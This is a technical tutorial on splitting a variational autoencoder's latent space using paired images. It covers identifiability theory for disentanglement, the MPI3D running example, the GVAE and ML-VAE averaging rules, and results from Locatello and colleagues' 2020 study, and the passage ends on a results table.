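# Splitting a variational autoencoder's latent space with paired data, and measuring the split

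## Latent spaces, generative factors and the case for paired data

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a machine-learning model that compresses each observation, typically an image, into a short vector of numbers and then rebuilds the observation from it. Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced the model. Each number in the vector is a latent dimension, and the set of all possible vectors is the latent space.

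Researchers have long hoped that single latent dimensions would match properties people recognise, with one number encoding an object's colour and another its size. Training on single images does not reliably achieve this, partly for mathematical reasons. Pairs of images help when the training procedure uses the fact that the two images share some properties. The model can then learn to encode what they share in one part of the latent vector and what differs in another.

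*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced the MPI3D dataset, which makes a good running example. Its images show a robot arm holding a small object inside a closed rig. Seven properties, called generative factors, determine each image: the object's colour (six options), shape (six) and size (two), the height of the camera (three), the colour of the background (three), and the angles of the arm's two joints (40 positions each). The dataset has three versions, made with real cameras, realistic rendering and deliberately simplified rendering (MPI3D toy). Each version contains one image of every combination, or 1,036,800 images. The factors are therefore statistically independent, which is rare in real data. For example, knowing the camera height of a randomly chosen image doesn't help predict its background colour or any other factor.

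An MPI3D toy image has 64 by 64 pixels in three colour channels, which makes 12,288 numbers. Seven would be enough to specify it.

### The encoder, the decoder and the objective

The encoder network compresses an image x by outputting a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each latent dimension j. These define a Gaussian, or bell curve, over the values that dimension might take for that image. Together, the Gaussians form the distribution q(z|x) over the latent vector z. To sample z, the model draws noise εⱼ from a standard normal distribution and computes zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ. This makes z a differentiable function of the encoder's outputs, so gradients can pass back through the sampling step during training. The decoder then takes z and outputs p(x|z), a probability distribution over images.

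Training adjusts the weights of both networks to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the dataset:

L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction. E is the average over draws of z from q(z|x), and log p(x|z) is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, so the term is high when the decoder can rebuild x from its compressed version, z. In the second term, p(z) is the prior, a fixed reference distribution that treats every latent dimension as an independent standard normal. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and β is a weight that the experimenter chooses.

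With β = 1 this is the original VAE, and L(x) is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model as a whole assigns to the image. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that the gap between the two is exactly the KL divergence from q(z|x) to the true distribution of z given x. Setting β above 1 gives the β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2017.

To compute a KL divergence, take draws from the first distribution and average the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping the two generally changes it. For two one-dimensional Gaussians it has a closed form, which *CONTRAST* (2024), a paper on an unrelated subject, works out in an appendix:

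KL(N(μ₁, σ₁²) ‖ N(μ₂, σ₂²)) = log(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / (2σ₂²) − 1/2

For a standard normal prior, the KL divergence of each latent dimension simplifies to ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), and the VAE's KL term is the sum over dimensions. A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to this sum. One with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 adds 0.82 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and reducing σ to 0.1 raises that to 2.31 nats.

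Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, interpret the KL term as a limit on how much information about the image can pass through the latent vector. A dimension whose mean is always 0 and whose standard deviation is always 1 carries no information about the image. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) uses this idea to classify a dimension as informative if its expected KL from the prior exceeds a chosen threshold.

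Raising β penalizes each nat of information in the latent code more heavily, so the model keeps only the information that most improves reconstruction. Burgess and colleagues showed this on dSprites, a set of white shapes on a black background, with a simplified model that received the true factors as input and passed them through a bottleneck of adjustable capacity. At 3.1 nats the reconstructions showed only the position of the shape. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. In a smaller test, with a blurred dot that could move left-right and up-down, an ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four latent dimensions, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. A high β also makes reconstructions blurrier.

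Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, gave a more specific account of why a high β helps. They split the average KL term into three parts: the information the latent vector carries about which image it came from, the total correlation, and a term that keeps each dimension close to its prior. Total correlation measures how far the latent dimensions are from being statistically independent, and they credited the β-VAE's success to the heavier penalty on it.

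### What counts as disentangled

A representation is disentangled if each generative factor has one or more latent dimensions of its own, and these encode nothing else. For the robot arm, turning only the base joint should change only the base-joint coordinate. Chen and colleagues call the definition "open to debate", and the scores in use formalise it differently, but most authors start from this intuition.

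The phrase "dimension or dimensions" covers two rather different goals. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) defines disentanglement so that each factor corresponds to one coordinate or to one group of coordinates, with no overlap between groups. The stricter goal is one dimension per factor, which for MPI3D means seven factors in seven separate dimensions. This is slightly awkward for object colour, because its six values have no natural order and a single dimension has to put them in one.

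The weaker goal is to assign one or more latent dimensions to a whole group of factors. A latent block is a set of latent dimensions treated as a unit. One block might hold camera height and background colour, and another the object and the joint angles. Factors can be mixed in any way inside a block, as long as the block contains nothing from the other group. A group of factors is block-identifiable when theory guarantees that a method can recover them as a group, though not one by one. The identifiability results in *Mechanistic Independence* (2025), for instance, concern subspaces (blocks) rather than single coordinates.

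The weaker goal is often sufficient. A user who wants to compare objects regardless of where the camera stood can drop the camera-and-background block without knowing what each number in it represents. But someone who wants to raise the camera without changing the background needs the stronger goal to be met.

### Why single images leave the axes undetermined

Take two factors only, the base-joint angle z₁ and the camera height z₂, and pretend that each follows a standard normal distribution, independently of the other. Define two new variables by turning the axes through 45 degrees:

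u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both u and v have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂, which is zero. Because u and v are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent, so (u, v) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). The cloud of points is round, so it looks the same after any rotation.

If one decoder produces images from z₁ and z₂, and a second converts u and v back into z₁ and z₂ and then applies the first, both produce the same images with the same frequencies. But neither u nor v corresponds to a single factor of the scene. An image with (z₁, z₂) = (1, 1) has (u, v) = (1.41, 0). Lowering the camera to z₂ = −1 without moving the arm changes (u, v) to (0, 1.41), so both coordinates change although only one factor did. Because the two decoders predict the same data, no number of single images can distinguish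 them.

The total correlation penalty does not help here, because u and v are as independent as z₁ and z₂. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *DSReg* that, with Gaussian latents, no criterion that depends only on the distribution of the representation can detect a rotation. Letting the model learn a more flexible prior does not solve the problem either. For a VAE with a simple decoder for binary data, *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) proves that, in the limit of many observed variables, the data determine the decoder only up to a rotation of the latent space.

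The form of the encoder can favour the true axes over rotated ones, which probably explains much of the success that VAEs have had in separating factors. The encoder outputs one standard deviation per dimension and no correlations between dimensions. Suppose that good reconstruction requires σ = 0.1 for the joint angle but only σ = 0.5 for camera height. If the axes are rotated by 45°, the encoder's noise has to be strongly correlated (a covariance of −0.12 against variances of 0.13). The encoder cannot represent this correlation, and its best approximation is about 0.96 nats per image worse than using the true axes at β = 1. Burgess and colleagues proposed this as one of the pressures that line latent dimensions up with factors. The advantage vanishes when two factors need equal precision.

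Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved the general result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), which appeared at ICML in 2019 and is usually cited by that date. Their theorem covers any two or more statistically independent factors with a density, Gaussian or not. For any such z, there are infinitely many invertible maps f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere. One way to build such a map is to transform each factor so that it is Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the first transformation. If a method finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z, that representation is completely entangled with respect to f(z), which accounts for the same images equally well. Hence, for arbitrary data, learning disentangled representations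 from single images is impossible without inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) in both the model and the data. The paper states explicitly that this does not rule out success in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit.

They then tested the existing biases by training more than 12,000 models: six VAE variants, seven datasets, six regularisation strengths per method (the setting that β controls in a β-VAE) and 50 random seeds, all with the same network architecture and ten latent dimensions. They scored every model with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training data, so a model with a good seed could score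 higher than one with better settings.

An uneven method is tolerable if one can spot the good runs, but Locatello and colleagues found no clear relation between the disentanglement scores and anything computable without labels, such as reconstruction error or the KL term. Choosing settings by their score on a labelled dataset matched or beat a random choice 80.7% of the time when the dataset and the score stayed the same, but only 54.9% when both changed. The split between settings and seed depends on the range of strengths they tried, so the 59% figure could change, but the seed's share is too large for that to matter much.

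Later work has identified assumptions under which single images are enough to recover the factors. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that independent factors are recoverable if small changes in different factors always move the image in perpendicular directions in pixel space, given some technical conditions and at most one Gaussian factor. The limit on Gaussian factors excludes the example above. Zheng and colleagues allow Gaussian factors but require that no two of them affect exactly the same set of pixels, and then look for the rotation in which each latent dimension affects as few pixels as possible. Both results are advances on 2019, but their conditions have to be checked against the data. Neither the perpendicularity condition nor the pixel-set condition is likely to hold in MPI3D, where the two joints move the same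 arm through much the same part of the image, and object colour and object shape both affect more or less the pixels the object can reach.

### What a second image adds

In the example with two Gaussian factors, suppose two images share a camera height but have independently drawn joint angles, so that (z₁, z₂) is (1, 1) for the first and (−1, 1) for the second. On the true axes, only the first coordinate changes. On the rotated axes, the pair becomes (1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), so both coordinates change. If training requires one latent dimension to take the same value for both images, the true axes satisfy this with no loss and the rotated axes cannot. The distribution of pairs can therefore distinguish the two decoders, even though they predict the same distribution of single images.

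Paired data provide weak supervision, since they show how observations are related but don't label the factors. In the usual formal version, an observation has d factors, a set S of them keeps the same values in both images, and the remaining k get fresh values. Locatello and colleagues' 2020 paper illustrates this with an MPI3D pair in which only the first joint and the background colour differ, so d = 7, k = 2 and S contains the other five factors. It also proves that such pairs can be enough to recover every factor separately, provided that S varies suitably from pair to pair. If S never varies, rotating the shared factors among themselves leaves every pair as consistent as before, so the shared factors can be recovered only as a block.

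## Choosing the pairs: what each kind of pairing can and cannot separate

How finely a model can separate the generative factors depends mainly on which factors the two images in a pair share, and on whether the set of shared factors changes from pair to pair. It also depends on how much the experimenter knows about that set, which varies a lot among the usual ways of collecting pairs.

### Where pairs come from

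In a fixed pairing, the set of shared factors is the same for every pair. Examples are a camera and a microphone recording the same event, or a photograph and its caption. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) built such a test set from rendered scenes and written descriptions in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. The image and text always agree on the object's shape and position, but only loosely on its colour. The direction of the spotlight appears only in the image, and the phrasing only in the text.

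In match pairing, different pairs may share different factors, but the experimenter always knows which ones. The term comes from *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), where Shu, Chen and colleagues point out that it is easier to collect photographs of different people wearing the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses. They call it share pairing when the images have exactly one factor in common, and change pairing when the images differ in exactly one. A robot operator who turns one joint, photographs the rig before and after, and records which joint moved is collecting change pairs. Shu and colleagues also study rank pairing, where the two images are unrelated and the experimenter notes only which has the larger value of some factor, such as object size.

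Sometimes the experimenter knows how many factors changed between the two observations in a pair, but not which ones. For example, each key press in a game might move one thing, with no record of what moved. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) uses a similar environment, where an agent nudges balls around a frame. In the simplest version, the learner knows that each nudge shifts one coordinate of one ball, but not which coordinate or how far.

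The easiest pairs to collect are nearby frames of a video, but we know only that few factors changed between them. Locatello and colleagues motivate their 2020 paper with the example of a filmed robot arm. Between two frames, some joints have moved and others have not, and a lamp may have failed.

### The theorem for sets that vary

In Locatello and colleagues' model, each pair has its own randomly drawn set S of d − k shared factors and fresh values for the other k factors. The same rendering function g produces both images and adds no noise, so any noise counts as another factor.

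Theorem 1, their proof that such pairs can reveal every factor separately, assumes the following:

- The factors are continuous and statistically independent, and fresh values come from the same distribution as the original ones.
- g is smooth and invertible and has a smooth inverse, so an image determines all its factors exactly.
- k is the same for every pair, and the learner knows it.
- For every factor i, two independent draws of S have a positive probability of overlapping in i and nothing else.
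- The learner has unlimited pairs.
- The learner considers only models that obey these same assumptions, and finds one that reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly.

Training does not require knowing S for any particular pair. Under these conditions, each learned latent dimension corresponds to one factor, though the order of the dimensions and the scale of each are arbitrary. The dimension for camera height might run backwards, or stretch some heights and squeeze others, but it would depend only on camera height.

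An example with three factors shows why this works. Suppose the factors are base-joint angle, camera height and background colour, and one of them changes per pair. In pairs where the background changes, two of the three latent dimensions must take the same value for both images. Those two depend only on the joint and the camera, because a dimension that depended on the background would almost certainly change with it. Likewise, the pairs where the joint changes give two dimensions that depend only on the camera and the background. Since there are only three dimensions, these two sets must share at least one, which can depend only on camera height. They cannot share both, because the one remaining dimension would then have to encode both the joint and the background, and the model would not be invertible.

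### What a fixed pairing leaves mixed

The earlier pair exposed a model that stored the rotated coordinates u and v instead of camera height z₁ and background colour z₂. Pairs that share both z₁ and z₂ cannot do this, because their two images always agree on u and v as well. If a pair has z₁ = z₂ = 1, both images get (u, v) = (1.41, 0). If the next pair has z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 1, both get (0, −1.41).

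Factors that always change together cannot be separated either, because a rotation turns two fresh draws into two other fresh draws. In general, the pairs cannot separate two factors if every pair either shares both or changes both.

The way a model encodes the independent block can also depend on the shared block, and the pairs can't rule this out. Suppose every pair shares camera height c and redraws the two joint angles a and b, again as standard normals. A model could store c as it is, but rotate the point (a, b) about the origin by an angle that depends on c before storing it. The angle might be 10 degrees for a low camera and 50 for a high one. Both images in a pair have the same c, so the model rotates both by the same amount and still matches the distribution of pairs exactly. But if someone changes only the stored camera height, the decoder reverses the rotation by the wrong angle,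 and the arm moves too.

Shu and colleagues call a block consistent with a set of factors if those factors never change while the block stays fixed, and restricted to them if changing the block changes nothing else. Disentanglement needs both. They prove that pairs sharing a set of factors guarantee consistency for that set but not restrictiveness, which fails under the camera-dependent rotation. Adding pairs that share the joint angles while the camera changes would rule out that rotation.

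In practice, the two properties were strongly correlated across the 864 models that Shu and colleagues trained on Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered objects in a coloured room. They trained each model to have only one of the properties, for one factor. The pairs do not guarantee this correlation, so Shu and colleagues attribute it to the networks' built-in biases.

In the proof of Theorem 1, Locatello and colleagues make the stronger claim that, with S fixed, neither block depends on the other's factors. The camera-dependent rotation is a counterexample whenever two or more factors change together. The theorem still holds, because the overlap argument needs only the half of the claim that is true, that the dimensions on which two images agree depend only on the shared factors.

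### What two or more views guarantee

A fixed pairing does guarantee that the shared factors can be identified as a block. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) define a learned block as identifying the shared factors c if it equals h(c) for some invertible function h. Such a block holds all the information about c and none about anything else, except what c itself reveals.

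Their theorems drop the assumption that the factors are statistically independent, so the shared factors may depend on each other and influence the rest. The theorems instead assume that one smooth, invertible function renders both images, that the density of the factors is smooth and positive almost everywhere, and that every non-shared factor has some chance of changing, with new values spread over a neighbourhood of the old one. The learner also has to know how many factors the pairs share.

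The central step of the proof is an argument by contradiction. Suppose the learned block depended on some non-shared factor at some point. Because everything is smooth, the block would also depend on that factor throughout a small region around the point. With positive probability, a pair falls in that region with two different values of the factor. The block would then differ between the two images, which violates the training constraint.

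Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove this for three ways of training. The first fits a generative model to the pairs, and is the closest to a VAE. The second trains an invertible encoder to give both images the same values in the shared block. The third allows any smooth encoder, but training must also maximise the entropy of the block, because otherwise the encoder could satisfy the constraint by mapping every image to one point. Contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to tell true pairs from mismatched ones, approximates this third objective.

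The theory was tested on synthetic data with five shared and five non-shared factors, by predicting each group from the learned block. The share of variance explained (R²) was 0.98 to 1.00 for the shared factors in every condition. For the non-shared factors it was 0.06 or 0.07 when all the factors were independent, 0.37 when factors were correlated within each group, and 0.80 when the shared factors also influenced the non-shared ones. The 0.80 is compatible with a perfect split, because even an exact copy of the shared factors would predict any factor they partly determine. A probe cannot distinguish this from leakage, so a split is much harder to judge on real data with correlated factors than on MPI3D, where every combination of factors appears once.

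Daunhawer and colleagues extend the result to two different kinds of sensor. Each sensor has its own rendering function and its own private factors, which the other sensor does not record and which must be statistically independent of everything else. In their simulations, R² was 0.95 or more for the shared factors and 0.00 for the private ones. On image and text pairs, the encoders captured shape and position well once they had three or four dimensions, and mostly discarded the private image factors. But a classifier could identify which of five phrasings the text used with 48 to 80% accuracy. They attribute this to phrasing being discrete, since the theorem covers only continuous factors. The encoders also captured object colour, which image and text share only loosely, once the encoding had enough dimensions.

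With more than two sensors, a fixed arrangement can separate the factors into finer blocks. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) consider any number of simultaneous views, each covering only some of the factors, as an X-ray and a blood test each show part of a patient's condition. Every view has its own smooth, invertible rendering function, and the factors may depend on one another. They prove that for any group of views, a learner can block-identify the factors that all views in the group cover. The overlaps of identified blocks are then also identified, with no additional learning.

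Their running example has six factors and four views. Views 1 and 2 share factors 1, 2, 3 and 5, and views 1 and 3 share factors 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a learner can also isolate the overlap, factors 1, 2 and 3, as a block. All four views contain factors 1 and 2, so no combination of the blocks can separate those two.

Yao and colleagues add that a learner can identify what remains of a block after removing the overlap, provided that the remainder is statistically independent of the overlap. But the camera-dependent rotation keeps the joint angles independent of camera height while making their encoding depend on that height, so independence is enough only when the remainder is a single factor.

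### The intersection arithmetic

The overlap condition in Theorem 1 excludes pairings in which few factors change. Each shared set has d − k members, so any two shared sets drawn from d factors have at least 2(d − k) − d = d − 2k members in common. They can overlap in a single factor only if k is at least (d − 1)/2, which for the seven factors of MPI3D means at least 3. If only one factor changes per pair, any two shared sets have five or more factors in common. The MPI3D pair that Locatello and colleagues use to illustrate their model has k = 2, so it also falls outside the theorem. Their experiments nevertheless run from k = 1 upwards, and training works best at k = 1.

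The limit comes from using only two shared sets at a time. With k = 1, take the six kinds of pair in which something other than camera height changes. Camera height is the only factor that all six share, so intersecting six sets isolates it where intersecting two cannot. For seven factors the numbers are:

| Factors that change (k) | Factors shared | Smallest possible overlap of two shared sets | Shared sets needed to isolate one factor |
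|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The proof in the paper's appendix extends to this case by a counting argument. Let A and B be two sets of factors, and let A′ and B′ be sets of latent dimensions of the same sizes, where A′ depends only on A and B′ only on B. A dimension in both A′ and B′ depends only on factors in both A and B. In an invertible model, the number of dimensions that depend only on a given set of factors cannot exceed the size of that set, so the overlap of A′ and B′ is no larger than the overlap of A and B. Similarly, the union of A′ and B′ is no larger than the union of A and B. The sizes of the overlap and union add up to the same total for both pairs, because A′ and B′ are the same sizes as A and B, so the overlaps must be equal in size, and so must the unions. The overlap of A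 and B therefore has its own matching set of latent dimensions, and the argument can be repeated to intersect it with a third set, then a fourth.

Results from Shu and colleagues support this. They prove intersection rules that can be applied repeatedly, and use them to show that change pairs for every factor, with the changed factor known, guarantee full disentanglement. This is the case k = 1, and their result allows discrete and correlated factors. They also trained on six combinations of two datasets in which different groups of factors changed. In five, the model isolated the factor common to both groups, as the intersection rule predicts. They traced the failure in the sixth to a sensitive training setting.

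Ahuja and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different set-up, where the learner sees each scene before and after each of a fixed list of shifts, and the same shifts apply to every scene. If each shift moves one factor and together the shifts cover all factors, the learner recovers every factor up to order, scale and offset, whatever the distribution of the factors. The learner must also assume that each shift moves only one factor. If it allows a shift to move several, it recovers only blocks of factors.

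When shifts move non-overlapping groups of factors, the factors inside each group stay linearly mixed. For instance, an agent that always moves a ball diagonally cannot learn to tell left-right from up-down. Overlapping groups remove this mixing. If four factors change in the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 1), each factor is the only one common to two groups, so the learner recovers all four. The learner must know which shifts belong to the same group, and groups of p factors require p times as many shifts.

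In image experiments with two to four balls, the correlation between learned and true coordinates averaged 0.98 to 0.99 when each shift moved one coordinate. When each shift moved two coordinates, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.87 with a limited set of shifts and 0.86 to 0.93 with shifts covering every pair of coordinates.

So for MPI3D, a simpler condition can replace k ≥ 3. For any two factors A and B, some pairs must share A while B changes, and some must share B while A changes. Changing one factor at a time satisfies this as long as each of the seven factors changes in some pairs.

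### Where real pairs depart from the theory

Five of the seven MPI3D factors are discrete, with between two and six values each, so a fresh draw often repeats the old value. The number of factors that differ is therefore often lower than the k an experimenter sets. If k = 1, each factor is equally likely to be redrawn, and the draw covers all its values, then the object's size stays the same half the time it is redrawn, and about 22% of all pairs consist of two identical images. Locatello and colleagues mention that some of their pairs may be identical.

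Video frames depart from the assumptions of Theorem 1 in another way, because a joint angle in the next frame is close to its old value rather than a fresh draw. The assumptions of von Kügelgen and colleagues allow this, since they only require new values to spread over a neighbourhood of the old ones. They do require the shared factors to be exactly equal, and Daunhawer and colleagues list measurement errors and occlusions among the accidents that break this equality.

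Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*, argue that natural pairs also differ in ways that depend on the scene. A filmed car may turn left or right, and captions vary more for complicated pictures than for simple ones. Standard contrastive methods assume the same spread of differences for every input, and according to Zhang and colleagues they often discard what the two members of a pair don't share. Discarding this information is harmless in the shared block of a split latent space, but the shared block then cannot replace the whole representation.

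Editing an image to make its partner gives imprecise control over what changes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared edits with changes to the true factors in a rendered dataset with seven classes of object. When they re-rendered the scene with new colours, a classifier on the learned representation identified the object's class perfectly. When they distorted the colours of the finished image instead, accuracy fell to 0.42. Accuracy was 0.33 when they rotated the image and 1.00 when they rotated the object in the scene. Small crops alone gave 0.14, which is chance for seven classes. Where a simulator or a rig is available, changing the scene is better than editing the image.

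A proof of identifiability also doesn't predict how well a trained model will do. Yao and colleagues compared their contrastive method with Ada-GVAE, the VAE that Locatello and colleagues designed for pairs whose set of shared factors varies, on a version of MPI3D with more complex objects. Identifiability theory covers both methods, but the contrastive method scored 0.42 and Ada-GVAE 0.11 on a disentanglement measure where 1 is perfect. Yao and colleagues suspect that Ada-GVAE did worse because it has to reconstruct complicated images, which their method doesn't do.

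### A procedure for choosing and checking pairs

1. List the factors and decide which need separating from which. If two blocks are enough, hold one group fixed in every pair and redraw the other. To rule out rotations that depend on the shared factors, add pairs that hold the other group fixed instead.

2. If each factor needs its own dimension, draw a grid with one row for each available kind of pair and one column for each factor, and mark every cell as shared or changed. For any two factors A and B, look for a row that shares A and changes B, and another that does the reverse. Two factors with identical columns can only come out as a block. For MPI3D with k = 2, it is enough to arrange the seven factors in a ring and change each pair of neighbours in turn, which takes seven kinds of pair.

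3. Count what really changed. On a labelled sample, compare the factors of the two images and tabulate how many differ. If many pairs are identical, redraw until the value is new. Without labels, inspect a few hundred pairs by eye, looking especially for changes that nobody intended, such as drifting light.

4. Check that both images show every factor they are meant to share. An object hidden behind the arm in one image breaks the pairing for its colour and shape.

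5. Where labels exist, try to predict the independent factors from the shared ones, using the labels alone. Whatever accuracy this reaches will look like leakage even in a perfect split, so subtract it before blaming the model.

6. Start with as many dimensions in the shared block as there are shared factors, then train a few models with one or two more and fewer. If the block is too small it loses shared factors, and if it is too large it has room for factors that the images share only some of the time.

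## Training when the shared factors change from pair to pair

Group-based VAEs average the two encodings of a pair of images in each latent dimension that should hold a shared factor. They then train the decoder to rebuild both images using that average in place of the separate encodings.

Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin introduced ML-VAE in *Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder* (2017), for images that come in groups with the same unknown value of some factor, such as pictures of objects of one shape. Hosoya introduced GVAE in *Group-based Learning of Disentangled Representations with Generalizability for Novel Contents* (2018). Both methods average the shared latent dimensions across a group, though they compute the average differently, and both need the experimenter to specify which dimensions are shared. Locatello and colleagues removed that requirement in their 2020 paper. Their Ada-GVAE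 and Ada-ML-VAE ("Ada" for adaptive) estimate the shared dimensions separately for each pair, so they also suit data where nobody recorded what changed.

### One training step

1. Encode both images with the same encoder. For every latent dimension, each image gets a Gaussian with its own mean and variance, known as the posterior for that dimension.
2. Decide which dimensions are shared. With GVAE and ML-VAE the experimenter supplies the set. The adaptive versions estimate it from the two encodings.
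3. For each shared dimension, replace the two posteriors with one average Gaussian. Leave the other dimensions alone.
4. Draw a latent vector for each image from its updated Gaussians, and decode both vectors with the same decoder.
5. Adjust the weights of the encoder and decoder to increase the objective:

L(x₁, x₂) = E[log p(x₁|z)] + E[log p(x₂|z)] − β · KL(q̃(z|x₁) ‖ p(z)) − β · KL(q̃(z|x₂) ‖ p(z))

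Here q̃ is the distribution over latent vectors after the averaging, and each E is an expectation over that image's q̃. This is the β-VAE objective summed over the two images, with the averaging as the only change.

Suppose a pair shows the robot arm at two base-joint angles, seen from the same camera height. If step 3 averages a dimension that stores the joint angle, the decoder receives an angle between the two and misplaces the arm in both reconstructions. Averaging a dimension that stores the camera height barely changes the reconstructions, because the two encodings are already nearly equal there. Training therefore favours encoders that keep changed factors out of the averaged dimensions.

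A penalty on the difference between the two posteriors would also encourage them to match on the shared dimensions. Locatello and colleagues prefer averaging because it is a hard constraint. The pair can have only one value per shared dimension, regardless of the size of the other terms in the objective.

### Two ways to average

GVAE takes the plain mean of the two means and of the two variances. ML-VAE multiplies the two densities, which adds their precisions (a precision is 1 divided by the variance) and weights each mean by its precision:

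GVAE: μ = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2 and σ² = (σ₁² + σ₂²)/2

ML-VAE: 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² and μ = σ²(μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂²)

If the two images have posteriors N(0, 1) and N(2, 0.25) for a shared factor, where the second number is the variance, GVAE averages the means to get 1 and the variances to get 0.625. ML-VAE adds the precisions, 1 and 4, to get 5, so its variance is 0.2 and its mean is (0 × 1 + 2 × 4)/5 = 1.6. The ML-VAE mean is closer to the second image's mean because the second posterior is more precise.

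In this example, the first image's posterior is N(0, 1), the same as the prior, so that image provides no information about the dimension. Combining the evidence by Bayes' rule would therefore leave the second image's N(2, 0.25) unchanged. ML-VAE comes closer to this result than GVAE does, but it counts the prior twice, once in each posterior, which pulls the mean towards 0 and makes the variance too small.

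The double counting raises the KL term when a dimension carries no information. If both images have the posterior N(0, 1), GVAE returns N(0, 1) and the KL term is zero, while ML-VAE returns N(0, 0.5) and the KL term is about 0.1 nats per image. In the first example, the KL term per image is 0.55 nats for GVAE and 1.68 for ML-VAE. This may partly explain why Ada-GVAE usually beat Ada-ML-VAE in the 2020 experiments, though Locatello and colleagues did not test it.

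### Guessing which dimensions are shared

To estimate the shared set, the adaptive methods compute a gap for each latent dimension, the KL divergence from the first image's posterior to the second's. A dimension that holds a shared factor should have a gap near zero. If the experimenter knows that k factors changed, the method leaves the k dimensions with the largest gaps alone and averages the rest. If k is unknown, it sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest gaps and averages every dimension below it:

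τ = ½(max δⱼ + min δⱼ)

For six latent dimensions with gaps of 0.02, 0.05, 3.1, 0.04, 2.2 and 0.9, the threshold is ½(3.1 + 0.02) = 1.56. The method leaves the dimensions at 3.1 and 2.2 unchanged and averages the other four, including the one at 0.9, even if its factor changed a little.

A mistake of this size does limited damage. When the two posteriors have the same standard deviation σ, the gap is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²), so a gap of 0.9 puts the means 1.34σ apart. Averaging moves each mean by 0.67σ, which is less than the standard deviation of the noise the model adds when it samples.

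Larger mistakes are possible because the largest gap sets the threshold. Suppose the encoder stores the base joint with σ = 0.1, and its mean moves by 1 between two images. The gap is 50 and the threshold about 25, so the method averages any other dimension whose mean moved by less than about 7σ. A changed factor could lose a good deal of information. The rule finds the right k only when every changed factor has a gap of at least half the largest, so Locatello and colleagues overstate it when they write that it always does if the encoder is disentangled. With gaps of 0, 0, 3.1, 0, 2.2 and 0.9, for example, three factors changed but the rule finds two.

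The gap also depends on which image comes first. For the posteriors N(0, 1) and N(2, 0.25) it is 8.8 in one direction and 2.3 in the other.

Pairs of identical images cause no trouble for Ada-GVAE. All gaps are zero, so no dimension is below the threshold and the method averages nothing. Averaging by GVAE's rule would have no effect anyway, because the two posteriors are identical.

The method does not meet all the assumptions of Theorem 1, because a trained VAE maximises a lower bound on finite data and uses an estimate of k. Locatello and colleagues cite a consistency result that partly closes this gap when β = 1 and both data and network capacity are unlimited.

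### The 2020 study

Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 weakly supervised models and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised ones on five datasets: dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D (rendered cars), SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and the real-camera version of MPI3D. The weakly supervised methods were GVAE, ML-VAE and their adaptive versions, each with six values of β from 1 to 16 and ten random seeds. The unsupervised models used the same six methods, regularisation strengths and 50 seeds as the earlier 12,000-model study. Every model had ten latent dimensions, used the same small convolutional networks and trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 64.

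In some runs the number of redrawn factors, k, was fixed at a value from 1 to d − 1. In others k was random for each pair, which is harder. The table below gives the median DCI disentanglement for the random setting. This score is 1 when each latent dimension helps to predict only one factor.

| Dataset | β-VAE | Best of six unsupervised methods | Ada-ML-VAE | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.186 | 0.304 | 0.294 | 0.479 |
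| SmallNORB | 0.280 | 0.327 | 0.341 | 0.338 |
| Cars3D | 0.225 | 0.278 | 0.456 | 0.540 |
| Shapes3D | 0.588 | 0.709 | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| MPI3D (real images) | 0.195 | 0.287 | 0.285 | 0.401 |

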